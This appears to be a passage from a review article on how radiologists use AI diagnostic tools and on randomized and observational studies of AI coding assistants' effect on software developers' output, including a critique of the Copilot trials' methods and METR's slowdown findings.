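Radiologists may also change their behaviour with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a working hospital system through 117,063 CT scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs. The AI there gave a yes-or-no answer. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year after its introduction, but only 12% by the second year.

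This could mean that they learned how reliable the AI was, or that they slipped into automation bias and stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot yet tell which. Some flags are false, so the ideal rejection rate is above zero. Patients' death rates barely changed after the rollout, which is reassuring, but the study has not yet estimated the AI's causal effect. The low weight given to AI in Salz's experiment may therefore be more typical of doctors' early encounters with a system than of their habits after two years.

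Too much trust can do harm. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Even among very experienced readers, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5%. Readers who gave an AI as little weight as Salz's team estimated would probably have been misled less often. Automation neglect therefore probably depends on the system, how it presents its advice and how long people have used it, rather than being a fixed trait of radiologists.

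### Separate roles or better teamwork?

Rajpurkar has taken the case for separation further than the experiment did. In July 2025, he and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an editorial in the journal *Radiology* that proposed three ways to divide the work. Salz was not an author. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the radiological society that publishes the journal, the three are:

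- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the patient's background from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- The hospital allocates cases by difficulty, some to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both.

"Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar told RSNA. Of the three arrangements, only the allocation of cases follows from Salz's experiment. The other two divide one case into separate tasks, which the experiment did not test. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilot programmes before adopting any of them.

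Other radiologists mostly want to improve how doctors and AI work together, though they were not responding directly to the editorial. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at a clinical technology company, agrees that the AI should lead on some tasks and the doctor on others. But she told Radiology Today that patients do not want AI to care for them on its own. If she is right, a policy that leaves half the cases to the AI would face resistance even where the law allowed it.

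Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, who worked with Salz's team, gave Knowable Magazine an example in favour of using both AI and radiologists. Suppose an AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. The radiologists will still catch some of the 5% that the AI misses. The experiment also found that, in theory, an ideal combination of the two would beat the AI alone. That gain is hard to get in practice because doctors also have to avoid overruling the AI when it is right.

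Kottler wants AI tools to state how confident they are, and wants doctors to learn when a tool is likely to fail. In Salz's experiment, CheXpert already gave a probability for every finding and the radiologists had studied 50 examples, so confidence estimates and a short introduction are probably not enough. Kottler also proposes tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI and talking to those who accept or reject its findings too often. The radiologists in the experiment received no such feedback, so the results are not evidence against this idea.

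## The software experiments: what an AI coding assistant did to output

Salz's other AI project measures software developers' output rather than their accuracy. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers who used GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week, with a plausible range of 6% to 46%.

The Copilot of 2022–23 was an autocompletion tool that suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. Unlike the coding agents of 2026, it could not take on a whole task, edit many files and test the result, so the project is evidence about an early kind of assistant, not about agents.

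### Three company trials

The data come from randomized trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The final samples contain 4,867 developers in total.

| Company | Trial period | Developers analysed | How chance decided access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,521 | About half got an email offering Copilot |
| Accenture (Southeast Asia) | Jul–Dec 2023 | 316 | 61% got an offer, training and encouragement from managers |
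| Unnamed manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,030 | All teams got access within about six weeks, in random order |

The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt Copilot. Peng (2024), one of the paper's two Microsoft authors, registered them under the paper's title in October 2024, after all three had ended. Registering a trial beforehand commits researchers to outcomes and methods before they know which give the most striking result. The late registration is a reason to check how far the result depends on the method, though it is not evidence of bias.

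Developers save small changes to their code as commits. They also build the code, compiling it into a working program, and a build fails if the code contains certain errors. When a piece of work is ready, they submit a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared project, and their coworkers review it. Cui and colleagues treat each pull request as one completed task.

Before the trial, Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week and had none in most weeks. Accenture's averaged only 0.13, because their code goes into clients' live systems and needs more checks. Output this irregular makes estimates imprecise, even with thousands of developers.

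### From an offer to an effect

Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% after the company sent two reminders in February 2023. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, since people who try a new tool may differ in skill or workload.

The researchers therefore use the random offer as an instrumental variable. This is something that changes who uses Copilot but has no other connection to how much they produce. The calculation is a division:

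effect on adopters = effect of the offer on output ÷ effect of the offer on adoption

The early Microsoft figures, which Cui and colleagues give in an appendix, show how it works:

1. Over the first 29 weeks, the offer raised pull requests by 3.91% (SE 3.83), which is not statistically significant.
2. The offer raised adoption by an average of about 17.6 percentage points over those weeks. (The appendix does not state this number, but its other figures imply it.)
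3. If an offer does nothing for people who ignore it, these extra adopters must account for the whole increase. Dividing 3.91% by 0.176 gives an effect on adopters of about 22.19%.

The division also scales up the uncertainty. The SE becomes 22.02, so the larger number is no more significant than the smaller one.

Step 3 is an assumption, and it is less likely to hold at Accenture, where developers may have worked harder just because their managers were taking an interest. The result also applies only to people who adopted Copilot because it was offered. A manager who offers Copilot without requiring it should expect an effect closer to the 3.91%, at least until more of the staff use it.

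The main analysis also uses data from after the trials, when everyone could use Copilot but the original treatment groups still used it more. The comparison became less informative as the control groups caught up, so Cui and colleagues weighted each week by the gap in adoption between the groups. At Microsoft, the weeks around March 2023 get the most weight.

The weighting is sensible, but the results depend heavily on it. Without it, the Microsoft estimate falls from 27.38% (SE 12.88) to 10.53% (SE 24.82), and the combined estimate falls from 26.08% (SE 10.3) to 18.73% (SE 15.1). Neither unweighted estimate is statistically significant. A preregistered plan would have removed any doubt about why the researchers chose this method.

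### How three noisy results become 26%

To combine the trials, the researchers weighted each estimate by 1/SE², so that more precise estimates count for more.

| Company | Rise in pull requests | SE | Share of weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.38% | 12.88 | 64% | 17.5 |
| Accenture | 17.94% | 18.72 | 30% | 5.4 |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 54.03% | 42.63 | 6% | 3.2 |
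| Combined | 26.08% | 10.3 | 100% | 26.1 |

The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but gets only 6% of the weight, because its teams differed in access for just a few weeks. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects Microsoft's results. The estimate amounts to about one extra pull request every four weeks at Microsoft and roughly one every ten months at Accenture, where pull requests are rare.

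In the abstract of the published version, the researchers added that results vary across the experiments. They suggest this could be because, for example, Accenture's developers use less common programming languages, which Copilot handles less well, or adopted Copilot to please their managers. But the standard errors are so large that chance alone could easily produce the differences.

Cui and colleagues also compare how each developer's output changed after adopting the assistant with the change among developers who had not yet adopted it. This comparison, which does not rely on the random offers, gives an increase of only 6.24% (SE 1.72). It deserves less trust than the experimental estimate, because developers choose when to adopt and may do so when their workload is changing. Still, such a low figure is a reason to take the bottom of the 6% to 46% range seriously.

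### Code quality and an abandoned trial

More pull requests are of little use if the code is worse. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by 9.88% (SE 3.28) among adopters, from a base of 60%. Other measures, such as the number of review comments and conflicts with colleagues' changes, showed no clear effect. At Accenture, however, the rate of successful builds fell by 17.40% (SE 7.12), while the number of builds rose by 92.40% (SE 26.78). Developers there may have accepted Copilot's suggestions and then compiled the code to see whether it worked. That could be efficient, or it could mean they were checking the code less carefully themselves.

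Accenture started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect on pull requests was −39.18% (SE 36.78). Nobody recorded when the control group began using Copilot, so the researchers had to assume that none of them did before October. Adding this trial lowers the combined estimate to 21.34% (SE 9.92), which is still statistically significant. The researchers had a good reason to leave the trial out of the main result, and they deserve credit for reporting it.

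### Did less experienced developers gain more?

Only Microsoft provided data on experience. By the end of the data, 81.6% of developers with below-median time at the company had adopted Copilot, compared with 72.1% of longer-serving developers. Among adopters, the estimated rise in pull requests was 39% for the newer group and 13% for the longer-serving one. The gap between junior and senior roles was wider, with estimated rises of 40% and 7%.

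These differences are not statistically significant. The p-value for time at the company is 0.21, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The p-value for seniority is 0.13.

Yet in the abstract, the researchers attribute "greater productivity gains" to less experienced developers without qualification, and the phrase remains in the published version. In the introduction, they more accurately call the evidence "suggestive". Some of their results are stronger. The offer of Copilot had a significantly larger effect on newer employees, but partly because more of them adopted it. The difference among adopters is also significant without the weekly weights, but the estimate for longer-serving adopters is then an 18% fall in pull requests. So there is some evidence that newer developers gained more, but its strength depends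 on the method.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did find that AI slowed experienced developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

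If Copilot users worked the same hours as before, 26% more pull requests would mean about 21% less time on each. The Copilot and METR studies looked at different tools and people, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. METR's volunteers knew their large projects extremely well, which leaves an AI less to add.

The two papers also use different measures of output. Becker and colleagues object to counting pull requests because developers might use AI to split the same work into smaller pieces. They avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before deciding who could use AI. Cui and colleagues reply in effect that each company's conventions keep the size of a pull request fairly stable, which is plausible for autocompletion, but they could not check it. METR's measure handles this problem better, while the Copilot trials covered far more developers in ordinary jobs.

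METR's result is dated too. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the missing developers and tasks probably make these estimates of time saved too low.

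As AI coding tools improve, it becomes harder to find people who will work without them. Microsoft ran into a milder form of this problem in April 2023, when it ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the control group were asking for access.

One way around this is to compare two AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants tried to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This measures progress between models, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

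### Coding agents and finished software

The 2026 studies of coding agents are mostly observational, so they depend on a good comparison for the people or firms that chose to adopt the agents. In one such study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent completed 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

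The 24% increase is close to the Copilot result, but the engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so it comes on top of whatever Copilot had added. The similar figures therefore do not show that agents are no better than autocompletion. The three researchers, all Microsoft employees, also found larger gains among the newest and the longest-serving engineers than among those in between. If that holds up, agents do not simply favour beginners.

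Two of Salz's coauthors have studied successive generations of the tools. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) use data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They match each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents are those that work alongside the developer.

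| Outcome | Autocompletion | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Software releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues regard their autocompletion result as consistent with the Copilot trials, but they compare their rise in commits with the trials' rise in pull requests. Both studies found increases in both measures, but of different sizes. Commits rose 36% in their study and 14% in the trials, while pull requests rose 11% in their study and 26% in the trials. Some of the difference may be due to how Demirer and colleagues average their results, which gives occasional contributors as much influence as busy ones.

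The gains shrink further down the table because people still have to review changes and decide what to release, and a tool that speeds up only the writing of code does not make those steps faster. A 26% rise in pull requests therefore need not mean 26% more finished software, which the Copilot trials did not measure.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also finds increases in output, using records from 718 firms. Pull requests rose by 5% after a firm adopted AI assistants, which is not statistically significant, and by 23% after it adopted agents. These figures include employees who never used the tools, so the 5% is best compared with the effect of offering Copilot, which was 4.66% (SE 3.56) in the combined early data from Microsoft and Accenture.

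Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in the number of work items that firms completed, even with agents, and their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewers had become the bottleneck. They took longer to review each change, left more comments and asked for revisions more often.
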